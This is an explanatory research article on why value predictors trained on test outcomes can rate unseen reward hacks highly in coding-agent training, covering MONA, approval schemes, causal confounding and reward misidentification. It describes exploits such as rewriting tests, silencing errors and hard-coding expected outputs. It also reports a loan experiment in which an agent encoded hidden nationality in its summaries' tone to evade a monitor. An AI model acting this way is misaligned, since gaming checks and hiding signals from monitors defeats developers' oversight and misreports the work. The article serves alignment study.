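# How value predictors trained on outcomes come to rate unseen exploits highly

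## Rewarding an agent with a prediction of its future success

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent acts, a checking procedure returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In long tasks, the reward often comes only at the end, long after the actions that earned it. Developers therefore look for ways to reward each action immediately, based on an estimate of how well the attempt will turn out. This estimate can come from a person, a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, or a value predictor, which is a model that takes a situation and an action and outputs the expected future reward or the chance of success.

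Developers usually train value predictors on the recorded outcomes of completed attempts. A predictor may learn features that merely correlate with success, in which case it can give a high score to unwanted behaviour that never occurred in its data.

### A coding agent and its tests

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how developers build a task in which an agent must fix a bug in a software project. They start from a change that real programmers made to close a reported issue, separate the fix from the tests that came with it, and roll the project back to its buggy state. The agent gets the project, and a script later runs the tests and returns pass or fail. Before using the script, the developers check that it returns fail on the buggy code and pass on the code with the original fix.

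The agent reads files, runs commands, edits code and finally submits. The full sequence of its thoughts, actions and observations is a trajectory. Every turn $t$ has a reward $r_t$, which here is 0 until the last turn and then 1 if the tests pass. The return from turn $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k ,$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. With $\gamma = 1$, every turn of a passing attempt has return 1 and every turn of a failing attempt has return 0, however clever or foolish the particular turn was.

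That final 1 is only the recorded reward, while the intended outcome is a project without the bug. An exploit (or reward hack) is behaviour that earns the reward without achieving the intended outcome. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes exploits from cases where an agent tries honestly but a thin test suite lets a wrong fix through. In an exploit, the agent seeks out a leak, for instance by fetching the original patch from the internet.

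Exploits differ in how many steps they need. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), calls an exploit single-step when one undesired action earns a high reward. The bug-fixing agent commits one if it reads the expected outputs in the test file and writes a function that returns exactly those values. An exploit is multi-step when at least two of its steps were needed for the return and neither was enough alone. For example, if the developers also let the agent write some of the tests that will check its fix, it can write correct but trivially easy tests and, some turns later, submit sloppy code that passes them. This exploit needs both steps because the easy tests gain little without the sloppy code, which would fail decent tests.

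### Optimizing one step at a time

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and Farquhar and colleagues designed it against multi-step exploits. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that picks in each situation $s_t$ the action with the best total of present and expected later rewards:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r(s_k,\pi(s_k))\Big] \Big).$$

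The expectation is the part that makes easy tests worth writing, because the reward for passing them flows back to the turn in which the agent wrote them. MONA deletes it and puts an approval term in its place:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \big( r^{I}(s_t,a) + r^{A}(s_t,a) \big).$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the instant reward for the action, and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This kind of approval is a foresight reward, which the agent receives now for predicted usefulness later. The agent can therefore still learn to take actions that help only later, such as reproducing the bug before changing the code, provided the overseer recognizes that they are useful.

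Under MONA, the reward for the turn in which the agent writes its tests doesn't depend on how easy they are to pass later. The agent gains from writing easy tests only if the overseer rates easy tests highly, and this holds even if the overseer doesn't notice the agent's plan. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this claim with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the present situation, reward and approval, but not later situations or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control those too.

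The MONA paper also tests the method on a task close to the running example. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for short Python problems and then code to pass them, while a second language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but, by design, not for coverage. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write simple tests and poor code, which earned a high measured return but did badly on held-out tests. With MONA and the same rewards, the measured return was lower and the held-out results were better. The experiment measured an agent's behaviour in a two-step toy setting, where the prompt told the model it was a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. The approval came from a general-purpose judge, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a value predictor supplies it.

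MONA does not address single-step exploits. Hard-coding the expected outputs earns reward in the same step, and that reward is part of $r^{I}$. The agent also still has an incentive to manipulate the approval, for example with a comment that makes a bad edit sound wise. Farquhar and colleagues answer that single-step exploits are often easier to detect, and they advise developers to make a step no larger than they can judge accurately. They also do not promise that multi-step exploits disappear altogether, because an agent can stumble into the set-up for one if the set-up happens to look good in its own right. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still describe the method as removing the incentive for multi-step exploits even where the overseer could not detect them.

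All the agent's foresight therefore comes from the approval, so the method is only as good as whatever produces the approval. One of the paper's theorems shows that if the approval equals the true value of each next situation under the best possible policy, the one-step agent is optimal over the whole task, but only with respect to the recorded reward.

### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues' one rule for approval is that it should not depend on observed consequences of the agent's action. They then describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety, with later ones depending more on what actually happens. Applied to the bug fix, the six are as follows.

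1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the fix themselves, and approves an action if it would help them do so. This is very safe and very restrictive, since the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action is on the assumption that the agent will carry on, without seeing what the agent does next. Judging a plan is easier than producing one, and Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases. Their main experiments use it.
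3. The overseer delegates the prediction to something more powerful, such as a prediction market or a research team. The trouble is that a good forecaster may foresee an exploit and simply price it in. Traders who noticed that the agent's tests were trivial would correctly predict a pass, and the overseer would reward the trick without knowing of it.
4. The overseer finishes the task personally from the point the agent reached, in a faithful simulator or for real, and pays the agent according to the result. An agent can then profit by nudging the overseer into completing an exploit unawares. Farquhar and colleagues saw this form of exploit return when a frozen model played the overseer's part.
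5. The agent itself finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases approval on the consequences. This protects only against exploits that rely on features the simulator lacks.
6. The overseer lets the real attempt run to its end and computes approval from the final reward. At that point MONA is ordinary reinforcement learning again, with no benefit left.

Current methods for training coding agents differ in how closely they tie the credit for a step to actual outcomes. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's environment to a chosen decision point, samples a different action there, and plays it out to the end. It then credits the original action with the difference between the two final results. Agents trained this way solved 41.7% of the 500 real bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for agents given outcome-only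 training for the same wall-clock time. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) instead credits each step using a general-purpose model's judgement of that step, and does not train that model on outcomes.

A value predictor fitted to outcomes is not among the six by name, and it is hard to classify. It scores an edit without information about what the edit will lead to, so it resembles delegation to a stronger forecaster, but its parameters come from a great many completed attempts. Farquhar and colleagues reject it. They list Math-Shepherd among the techniques their rule excludes, which labels a step in a mathematical solution by completing the solution several times and checking the final answers.

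*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a small test of MONA with learned approval. It uses a gridworld from the original paper in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. Heath replaced exact approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting the exploit, and rewarded the agent with the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with exact approval. This is weak evidence that learned approval prevents the exploit. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, where the original used about a million, and, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The set-up also favoured the method, because one of the classifiers was trained on data in which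 the exploit was labelled.

### Why developers train on outcomes anyway

Outcome labels require no human judgement. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, released 2,438 Python tasks with runnable code and unit tests, which can label every attempt however many times an agent is run. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe the cost of paying people to label solutions step by step as prohibitive. They instead generated six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 mathematics problems, then ran eight fresh completions from each step to measure how often the answer came out right. The best-known human-labelled set they compare against has roughly 265,000 samples.

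The other pressure is that test results come late and carry little information. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, describe two failed attempts at a bug. In one the agent reproduces the fault and finds the responsible module but does not finish; in the other it browses unrelated files. Both get zero. What a developer would like to have instead is the value of the unfinished attempt, which Yao and colleagues define as the probability that it will pass the tests if the agent continues under its present policy:

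$$V(h_t) = \Pr\big[\,y = 1 \mid h_t\,\big],$$

where $h_t$ is everything up to turn $t$ and $y$ is the final test result. With a good estimate of this number one can drop hopeless attempts early, choose among several, or reward progress.

Researchers have built working predictors of a coding agent's success. All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes one trained on SWE-Gym attempts. Its training targets come from passing the test result backwards through each trajectory, so that an action's target is the next action's target multiplied by $\gamma$. A later predictor from the same project learned from rubric labels, which describe how the agent behaved during an attempt, and from one realized outcome, code survival (whether the agent's code lasted). When it chose among eight attempts on tasks where some attempts succeed and some fail,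 its choices succeeded 73.8% of the time, against 57.9% for a random choice (OpenHands, 2026). *SWE-RM* (2025) goes further by using a learned verifier, a model that reads a finished attempt without running any code, as a reward in training. The resulting agent scored three percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified than agents trained on test execution. These gains explain why people resist advice to keep outcomes out of the reward.

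### The recipe

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) gives a simple version of the method. The method estimates the expected return after the agent takes its next action $a$ in situation $s$, where $s$ is the history of the attempt so far. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is written $Q(s,a)$.

The developer first runs the current agent many times, several times on each task, so that the same situations recur. For every pair $(s,a)$, let $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ be the set of trajectories that pass through it. The label for the pair is the average of the returns that followed:

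$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{G}(s,a)} \; \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k ,$$

where $t$ is the turn at which $\tau$ reaches the pair. After scaling the labels to lie between 0 and 1, the developer fits a model $Q_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, by minimizing a soft cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,\hat{Q})}\Big[\hat{Q}(s,a)\log Q_\phi(s,a) + \big(1-\hat{Q}(s,a)\big)\log\big(1-Q_\phi(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

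Suppose ten recorded attempts contain the same state-action pair, in which the agent has located the faulty function and changes a boundary check. If seven of those attempts passed the tests, the label is 0.7 (with $\gamma = 1$). "Soft" refers to this fractional label. The loss for the pair is smallest when $Q_\phi$ also outputs 0.7, so the model learns to reproduce the pass rate for pairs in its training data.

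Finally, the developer trains the agent to take actions that $Q_\phi$ scores highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the previous agent, whose attempts supplied the data. Choudhury reports large gains from this on a household text game, but also that the agent over-optimized the predictor.

Other papers use the same method with small changes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two common estimates for mathematical reasoning, the soft average and a hard label that is 1 if any sampled completion reaches the right answer. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of the repeated runs with a temporal-difference method, which builds the label for a step partly from the model's own scores for neighbouring steps. It reports more than eight times the compute efficiency of its baselines.

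Many of these papers call the result a process reward model, the general name for a model that scores each step of an attempt. Zhang and colleagues object that this blurs the difference between checking whether a step is correct and estimating whether the attempt will end well. Labels from later outcomes teach a model to do the second, so a model fitted to them is a value predictor.

The labels in these formulas depend only on $r$, the recorded reward, and not on the intended outcome. The averages exist only for pairs that occurred. Choudhury could arrange for situations to repeat in a text game with short commands, but the full history of a long coding session will hardly ever repeat word for word. Most labels in such sessions come from a single attempt, and the model has to score new histories by their resemblance to old ones, though the loss does not determine which resemblances count.

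Suppose no agent in the recorded attempts ever made the test program quit early and report success, and an agent now tries it. No label covers that action, but $Q_\phi$ will still give it a score, and if the score is high, training will push the agent towards the action. What score will $Q_\phi$ give to an exploit that is absent from its training data?

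## What a predictor trained on outcomes can learn

Many functions fit the recorded attempts in the training data equally well but give an unseen exploit very different scores, so the predictor's score for that exploit depends on which of these functions it has learned to approximate.

### Functions that agree on the recorded attempts

Consider finished attempts, whose outcome is a fact and not a probability. For an attempt $x$, let $y(x)$ be the recorded reward and $y^*(x)$ the intended outcome, each either 1 or 0. A model trained to predict success might approximate any of these functions:

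- the intended-outcome function, $f_I(x) = y^*(x)$
- the recorded-reward function, $f_R(x) = y(x)$
- the correlate function, $f_C(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi(x)$ lists surface features of the attempt, such as a clean final log, and $g$ turns the list into a score

Most of the features in $\phi$ are outcome correlates, which accompany success in the training data but do not cause it.

Suppose the data contain no exploits and the test results are correct for every recorded attempt. Then $y = y^*$ throughout the data, so $f_I$ and $f_R$ give identical scores on it. The correlate function matches them too if its features are detailed enough to separate the recorded successes from the recorded failures. The training loss depends only on the recorded attempts, so functions that agree on those attempts have the same loss, however they score others. A held-out test set from the same source doesn't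 help distinguish them, because it contains no exploits either.

Suppose an agent makes the test program quit early and report success. The bug is still there, so $f_I$ gives 0, but the script records a pass, so $f_R$ gives 1. The correlate function $f_C$ gives a high score if the attempt ends the way successful attempts usually end. If the developers then run the official tests on a clean copy of the project, where the trick has no effect, the recorded reward and $f_R$ are both 0. The transcript of the attempt is unchanged, so the score from $f_C$ is too, and an agent that receives $f_C$ as its foresight reward is still rewarded for the trick.

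*MiRL* (2026) trains agents that work in a computer terminal. To cover part of the gap between $f_I$ and $f_R$, it adds a separate reward for the agent's behavior during the task.

In one small experiment, a network seems to have learned to compute something like $f_C$. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a network to reproduce the reward in a grid game, where an agent earns 1 for moving onto a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network closely matched the true reward on the game's own moves. But an analysis of which pixels affected its output suggested that it had instead learned to return 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is. This rule gives the correct reward in the game because the agent covers the block when it arrives.

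Michaud and colleagues then made images by hand to test this. The network returned about 1 when they deleted the goal, and about 0 when the board had two goals, even though the agent had just reached one of them. The network predicted the reward for single moves, so it was a reward model, not a value predictor. It was trained on the true reward, so its labels contained no human error.

Agents trained on this network's output still did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a version of the game with two goals, so an incorrect reward function does not always produce a bad agent. Michaud and colleagues describe a case that would expose the error, in which an object wipes the goal blocks off the board. The learned function would reward the agent for going to that object, though nothing like this occurred in training.

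### An invented example with four features

The following numbers are invented. A developer has 1,000 recorded attempts, 500 successes and 500 failures, and none is an exploit. The predictor has access to four features of each attempt. In the table, the factor for having a feature is the share of successes that have it divided by the share of failures that have it, and the factor for lacking a feature is the share of successes that lack it divided by the share of failures that lack it.

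| Feature | Successes | Failures | Factor if present | Factor if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a test file | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| No errors shown at the end | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Confident closing claim | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Patch visibly addresses the bug | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.25 |

Successes and failures are equally common, so the odds of success start at 1. If the features are independent given the outcome, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one factor per feature, and the score is the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds.

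Take an unseen exploit in which the agent rewrites the failing test, silences the error output and announces that the bug is gone, without touching the faulty code. It has the first three features in the table and lacks the visible patch. Its odds are

$$3 \times 3 \times 1.8 \times 0.25 = 4.05,$$

which gives a score of $4.05/5.05 = 0.80$. Now take a correct fix with a visible patch and nothing else: the agent leaves the tests alone, an error message remains on the screen, and the closing note is hesitant. Its odds are $0.5 \times 0.14 \times 0.2 \times 4 \approx 0.057$, and its score is 0.054.

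The table below sets these scores beside those of the other two functions, with a few more attempts for comparison.

| Attempt | $f_I$ | $f_R$ | $f_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix with all four features | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Fix with everything except a test edit | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Failure with only a confident claim | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Unseen exploit | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| The same exploit, official tests run on a clean copy | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
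| Correct fix with only a visible patch | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The predictor scores the exploit below an ordinary good fix. But an agent that can't find the bug can only choose between an honest failure, scored at 0.03, and the exploit, scored at 0.80.

Every label in the data is correct, and in a sense so is the 0.80. About 49 of the 500 successes and 12 of the 500 failures have exactly the exploit's combination of features, and 49 out of 61 is 0.80. The 49 are genuine successes whose patches don't look like repairs, perhaps because the fault was somewhere unexpected. The predictor gives the exploit the pass rate of all 61 cases because the four features don't distinguish it from them.

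Four features are too few to reproduce the labels exactly, so $f_C$ fits these data less well than $f_I$ would. But a model that only reads the attempt can't compute $f_I$ exactly, and using the surface features lowers its loss. A predictor that used only the patch would classify 80% of the attempts correctly, while one that used all four features would classify about 88% correctly. Training on these data therefore rewards using the log, the tests and the tone as well as the patch.

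In this example, an agent gains most by removing errors from the screen. Going from visible errors to none multiplies the odds by 21 (3 divided by one seventh), while going from no visible patch to a visible one multiplies them by only 16. Hiding an error message is also usually much less work than repairing the code.

This all assumes that the features are independent within the successes and within the failures, so knowing one feature in either group doesn't help predict the others. Real features are correlated. For example, an agent with a clean log has more reason to sound confident. If the confident claim added no information beyond the clean log, its factor would drop out and the exploit would score 0.69.

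Other dependences between the features matter far more. The shares in the table are compatible with a score of either 0 or 1 for the exploit, if the predictor tracks combinations of features. If every successful attempt that edited a test also had a visible patch, no success would have the exploit's profile, and the score would be 0. If all 100 successes without a visible patch had the other three features, and no failure had this combination, the score would be 1.

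So the 0.80 comes from the assumption, not the shares. The assumption describes a model that adds up evidence feature by feature, as logistic regression does, and a large network may or may not work that way. The example shows that a predictor trained on clean data with correct labels can give an exploit a high score, but not how often real predictors do.

### Where the association comes from

A feature can be associated with success without contributing to it. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) analyses this with causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first influences the second. In the paper, $Y$ is the label, $X$ is the input and $Z$ is information that should not affect the prediction. Its examples are text classifiers, but the same analysis applies to coding attempts.

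Some of the features a predictor sees are effects of the outcome it predicts. A working fix stops the errors and gives the agent grounds for a confident report, so a clean log and a confident claim are effects of success. But an agent can also produce either one without fixing the bug, by redirecting the error output or writing the claim. The patch is a cause of the outcome, because its code determines whether the program works.

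A feature can also correlate with the label because they share a cause, which Veitch and colleagues call confounding. If a bug is easy, the agent is more likely to fix it and also more likely to have turns left to add a test. Test edits then correlate with success even if they don't contribute to it.

The other mechanism is selection, where an attempt's chance of entering the data depends on both the label and the feature. Veitch and colleagues give as one example a set of film reviews limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, the restriction creates a link between genre and score. Deletion is also this kind of selection, because developers consider features and outcomes together when deciding what to remove.

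Veitch and colleagues then define the property that a predictor free of such associations would have. Let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$. The predictor in the invented example fails this condition badly. Adding a confident closing sentence to a hesitant attempt multiplies its odds by 9, though the sentence changes nothing in the project.

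Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw much the same picture for chatbot reward models in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. In their graph, a response has causal factors, which affect its quality, and non-causal factors, such as length or flattery. Both affect the predicted reward, and the effect of the non-causal factors leads to reward hacking. They also point out that many existing remedies require developers to name the spurious features in advance, which is hard for exploits that nobody has thought of.

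*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) includes a graph in which the true reward depends on things the learner cannot observe. An execution-free verifier and a value predictor that reads only the transcript are both in this position when they judge code. The outcome depends on what the program does when it runs, so the model has to rely on whatever in the text tends to accompany a working program.

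### Low error and bad behaviour

A small average error rules out a serious error on a particular behaviour only if the data include that behaviour often enough.

Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution consists of one exploit $x_e$, correctly labelled as bad work, and the predictor's average squared error against the intended outcome is $L$. The exploit alone contributes $\varepsilon\,(f(x_e)-y^*(x_e))^2$ to that average, so

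$$|f(x_e) - y^*(x_e)| \le \sqrt{L/\varepsilon}.$$

With $L = 0.001$ and an exploit that makes up one attempt in a thousand, the bound is 1, which excludes nothing because scores lie between 0 and 1. In exploit-free data $\varepsilon$ is 0, and no value of $L$ constrains the exploit's score. If $x_e$ has the highest score among the available attempts, an agent that maximizes the score will choose it. The agent's regret, the true reward it gives up compared with the best available choice, is then as large as it can be.

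*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a theorem of this type for reward models fitted to comparisons. The theorem assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the model has the same form, and that a person comparing two actions picks the better one more often but not always. Under these assumptions, the standard fitting method's error in the weights shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, when measured along the directions that the data cover.

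They then construct a case with four actions, whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between the actions worth −0.9 and −1. The remaining one compares the action worth −1 with the action worth 0, and it alone determines the weight of one feature. With probability about 0.27, the person picks the worse action in that comparison, and the fitted reward then ranks one of the two worst actions highest. An agent that maximizes the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 however large $n$ becomes. If the method instead lowers its estimates for actions that the data cover thinly, a strategy known as pessimism, the regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

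The theorem shows that such a case exists, not that every reward model behaves this way. The cause in that case is one unlucky answer to a comparison that appears only once in the data, rather than a correlate of outcomes. Exploit-free data have even thinner coverage, because they contain no comparisons that involve the exploit.

Tien and colleagues observed the same gap between accuracy and behaviour in simulated robots. They trained reward models on 52,326 pairwise comparisons of trajectories for each of three tasks. The models picked the better trajectory in 93% to 98% of held-out pairs. Robots trained on these learned rewards succeeded in 10% of attempts at reaching a target, 60% at feeding a patient and 1% at scratching an itch. Robots trained on the true reward succeeded in 83%, 99% and 97%.

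In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training trajectories, so the model learned to reward a smaller signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. A spoon that travelled past the mouth and behind the patient's head therefore scored higher than one that fed the patient. Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for this combination of low test error and poor behaviour under optimization. Their models scored robot behaviour rather than predicting later success, so this is also evidence about reward models.

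Two other works attribute the pattern to limited coverage in the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, defines a reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well a model predicts preferences on the responses in its training data and on those of the agent trained against it. Training the agent moves its responses into regions where the data barely constrain the model. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots, notes that a learned reward may fit its training data but miss the person's intent, and assign arbitrary or misleading values to novel states. If the values were merely arbitrary, an exploit would be as likely to score low as high. The outcome-correlate account instead predicts high scores for exploits in particular, because an agent that cheats on a task usually ends up with something that looks finished.

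A more general result also holds for any training method. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates and re-derives a theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues on when one reward function is hackable relative to another, meaning that the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Such a pair exists if the functions don't rank all policies identically, neither function rates all policies as equal, and the set of policies considered includes every slight variation on at least one of its members. Under these conditions, any predictor that ranks policies imperfectly will put some pair in the wrong order.

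This result is weaker than it sounds because the theorem covers only finite sets of situations and actions, gives no size for the reversal, and does not imply that training will find the pair. The same paper states that small, rare reversals are unlikely to raise meaningful safety concerns.

Most of that paper is about errors in predicting what the environment does next, and it finds that a sufficiently short planning horizon keeps the harm from them small. These errors cannot affect the choices of an agent trained with MONA, because it optimizes only the present step. The short horizon does not protect the agent against errors in $Q_\phi$, which enter the reward for that step directly.

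### Failures that look similar

A predictor may also rate cheating highly because its training data contained cheating. If some of the 500 successes were exploits labeled 1, a high score for similar exploits would match the labels, and the remedy would be to find those exploits and correct their labels. In the invented example every label is right, and a developer who searched the data for exploits would find none. In practice it is harder to tell whether an exploit was unseen, because the training data is a large set of long transcripts that perhaps nobody has read.

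Random scoring noise shrinks with more data, but the exploit's high score would remain. The score for the exploit's profile in the example rests on about 61 attempts, so a fresh sample of 1,000 would typically move the observed pass rate by about 0.05. A sample of a million would bring it closer to 0.80 and no closer to 0. Noise can still mislead an agent that picks the highest of many scores, since the highest score tends to include a lucky error, and the theorem of Zhu and colleagues depends on such an error. The two problems can also compound each other. Tien and colleagues test noise in the stated preferences as a separate factor and find that it can make reward misidentification worse.

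Finally, the agent may generalize badly even though the reward was correct throughout training. The standard example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained on it can confuse running to the right with getting the coin, as *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalizes this as a shift from training levels that mostly don't distinguish the true goal from a proxy to deployment levels that mostly do.

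This has the same structure as $f_I$ and $f_C$, with recorded attempts in place of training levels and exploits in place of deployment levels. With an outcome correlate, though, the error is in the predictor, which the agent may be optimizing perfectly, whereas in CoinRun the reward was right and the agent's policy went wrong.

One can tell whether a failure comes from the learned reward or from the agent's training by having the predictor score both the agent's behaviour and some good behaviour. Tien and colleagues did this, and their learned rewards gave the failing robots higher scores than the successful ones, so the fault lay in the reward. If the failing robots had scored lower, the fault would have been in the agent's training.

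### An honest fix that rewrites a wrong test

The definitions need checking against a case where editing the tests is the right thing to do. In a hypothetical example, a function rounds prices to the nearest cent, the issue report calls for rounding half-cents to the nearest even cent, and an old test still passes only if they round up. A competent programmer changes the function and corrects the test.

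This attempt achieves the intended outcome, so it is not an exploit, and the intended-outcome function gives it 1. The recorded-reward function gives it 1 if the developers included the corrected expectation in the official tests, and 0 if their script restores the old test before running. In the second case, honest work gets the wrong reward. The correlate function gives it 0.98, because the attempt has all four features.

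The definition of an outcome correlate fits this case less cleanly. By that definition, a correlate does not make the work successful, but here the test edit is part of the work. Whether editing a test file is a correlate or a cause depends on whether the new expectation matches what the issue asks for. Tien and colleagues similarly note that a variable may be causal in one context and not in another, and Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge, for each application, whether a dependence is spurious. A predictor that was completely invariant to test edits would meet Veitch and colleagues' condition and still be wrong here, because it would score a fix that leaves the old expectation in place as highly as one that corrects it.

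Now suppose the function was right and only the test was wrong, so the correct fix is to change only the test. The agent changes the test, the log is clean, the closing note is confident, and there is no patch to any faulty code. The exploit has the same features, so the correct fix also scores 0.80. Reweighting the four features cannot separate the two attempts, because any function of those features must give them the same score. A predictor could separate them only by comparing the new test with the issue report. If the surface features already predict the outcome on data without exploits, learning to make that comparison would not improve its predictions on that data.

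## Predictors that are right about a flawed reward

A predictor close to the recorded-reward function $f_R$ has learned how the checker works. When an agent tries a trick that appears nowhere in the training data, the predictor scores it highly because the trick will pass the checker. The forecast is correct, but the developers trained the predictor to forecast the recorded reward when they wanted the intended outcome.

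One can split a predictor's error on an attempt $x$ into two parts:

$$f(x) - y^*(x) = \big(f(x) - y(x)\big) + \big(y(x) - y^*(x)\big).$$

More data or a larger model shrinks the forecasting error $f(x) - y(x)$. The checker's error $y(x) - y^*(x)$ does not depend on the predictor, and it equals 1 for an exploit that fools the checker. Suppose a weak predictor gives such an exploit 0.3. This is 0.7 below the reward but only 0.3 above the intended outcome of 0. If the developers improve the predictor until it outputs 1, the forecasting error disappears but the gap from the intended outcome grows to 1, so a more capable predictor does more harm on exploits of this kind.

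### Hidden nationality in loan applications

The closest experiment to this case is a loan task in the MONA paper. Farquhar and colleagues generated loan applications that list the applicant's nationality, income, expenses and a few other facts. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses, flipped 30% of the labels at random, and then made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. Comparing income with expenses therefore gives the correct label 70% of the time, while nationality gives it every time.

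The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, first summarizes the application. A frozen language model acting as a monitor rates the summary from 0 to 10 for references to nationality, and the agent is penalized 0.1 per point. The agent then sees only its own summary and answers "accept" or "reject", earning +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The designers wanted the agent to ignore nationality, which limits its average reward on the decision to at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

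With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored above that limit while the monitor's penalties stayed close to zero. It had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. When a Welsh and an English applicant had identical finances, the agent noted a very low debt-to-income ratio for the Welsh applicant and warned that the English applicant's margin needed careful consideration. The monitor seems to have had little effect, since the agent still hid references to nationality in one run where Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and rewarded them. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

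To show that the signal caused the decisions, they changed the nationality on each application and kept the other facts and the label the same. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply. The MONA agent, whose summaries earned approval only from the monitor, scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change did not affect its score.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of the approval. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still optimized one step at a time and could not coordinate its actions across steps. The hidden signals still reappeared, and the same intervention showed that nationality was again driving the decisions.

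Nobody had trained the frozen model to decode anything, but the signal still raised the reward. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the frozen model accepts 60% of applicants after a neutral summary, 85% after a warm one and 35% after a cool one. For a Welsh applicant, whose label is always "accept", a warm summary raises the expected reward from 0.2 to 0.7. For an English applicant, whose label is always "reject", a cool summary raises it from −0.2 to 0.3. An agent trained on these rewards will learn to write warmly about the Welsh and coolly about the English, even if it never learns what the frozen model does with the text.

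This approval came from running the decision, so the experiment tested an agent with an outcome-based reward and no value predictor. But a value predictor trained on many such runs minimizes its loss by predicting their average result, so a perfectly trained one would reward the agent in the same way. It would need the original application in its input. If its input were only the summary, it could not distinguish which applicants a warm summary would help, and the tone would not increase the reward until the agent already used it as a code.

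According to one of the paper's theorems, if the approval for an action equals the expected later reward when some expert policy takes over, the one-step agent gets at least as much reward as that expert from every situation. Like the theorem about perfect approval, this guarantee covers only the recorded reward.

### A market that prices in the trick

Farquhar and colleagues use the same loan task to illustrate the prediction market, one of their six ways to build approval. Some traders notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. They have no reason to mention that the designers would object.

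A value predictor trained on recorded rewards is in the same position as the traders, because its loss depends only on how accurately it forecasts those rewards. The overseer could settle the market on a better question, such as whether a later audit would find the decision fair. This would help to the extent that the audits are good, but someone would have to measure the intended outcome, and developers use recorded rewards because measuring that outcome is expensive. Heath makes a related point about his gridworld classifiers, that replacing exact approval with a learned model brings back the oversight problem in another form.

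### Agents that learn the checker

The evidence that models do learn how a checker works, as distinct from the task, comes from agents.

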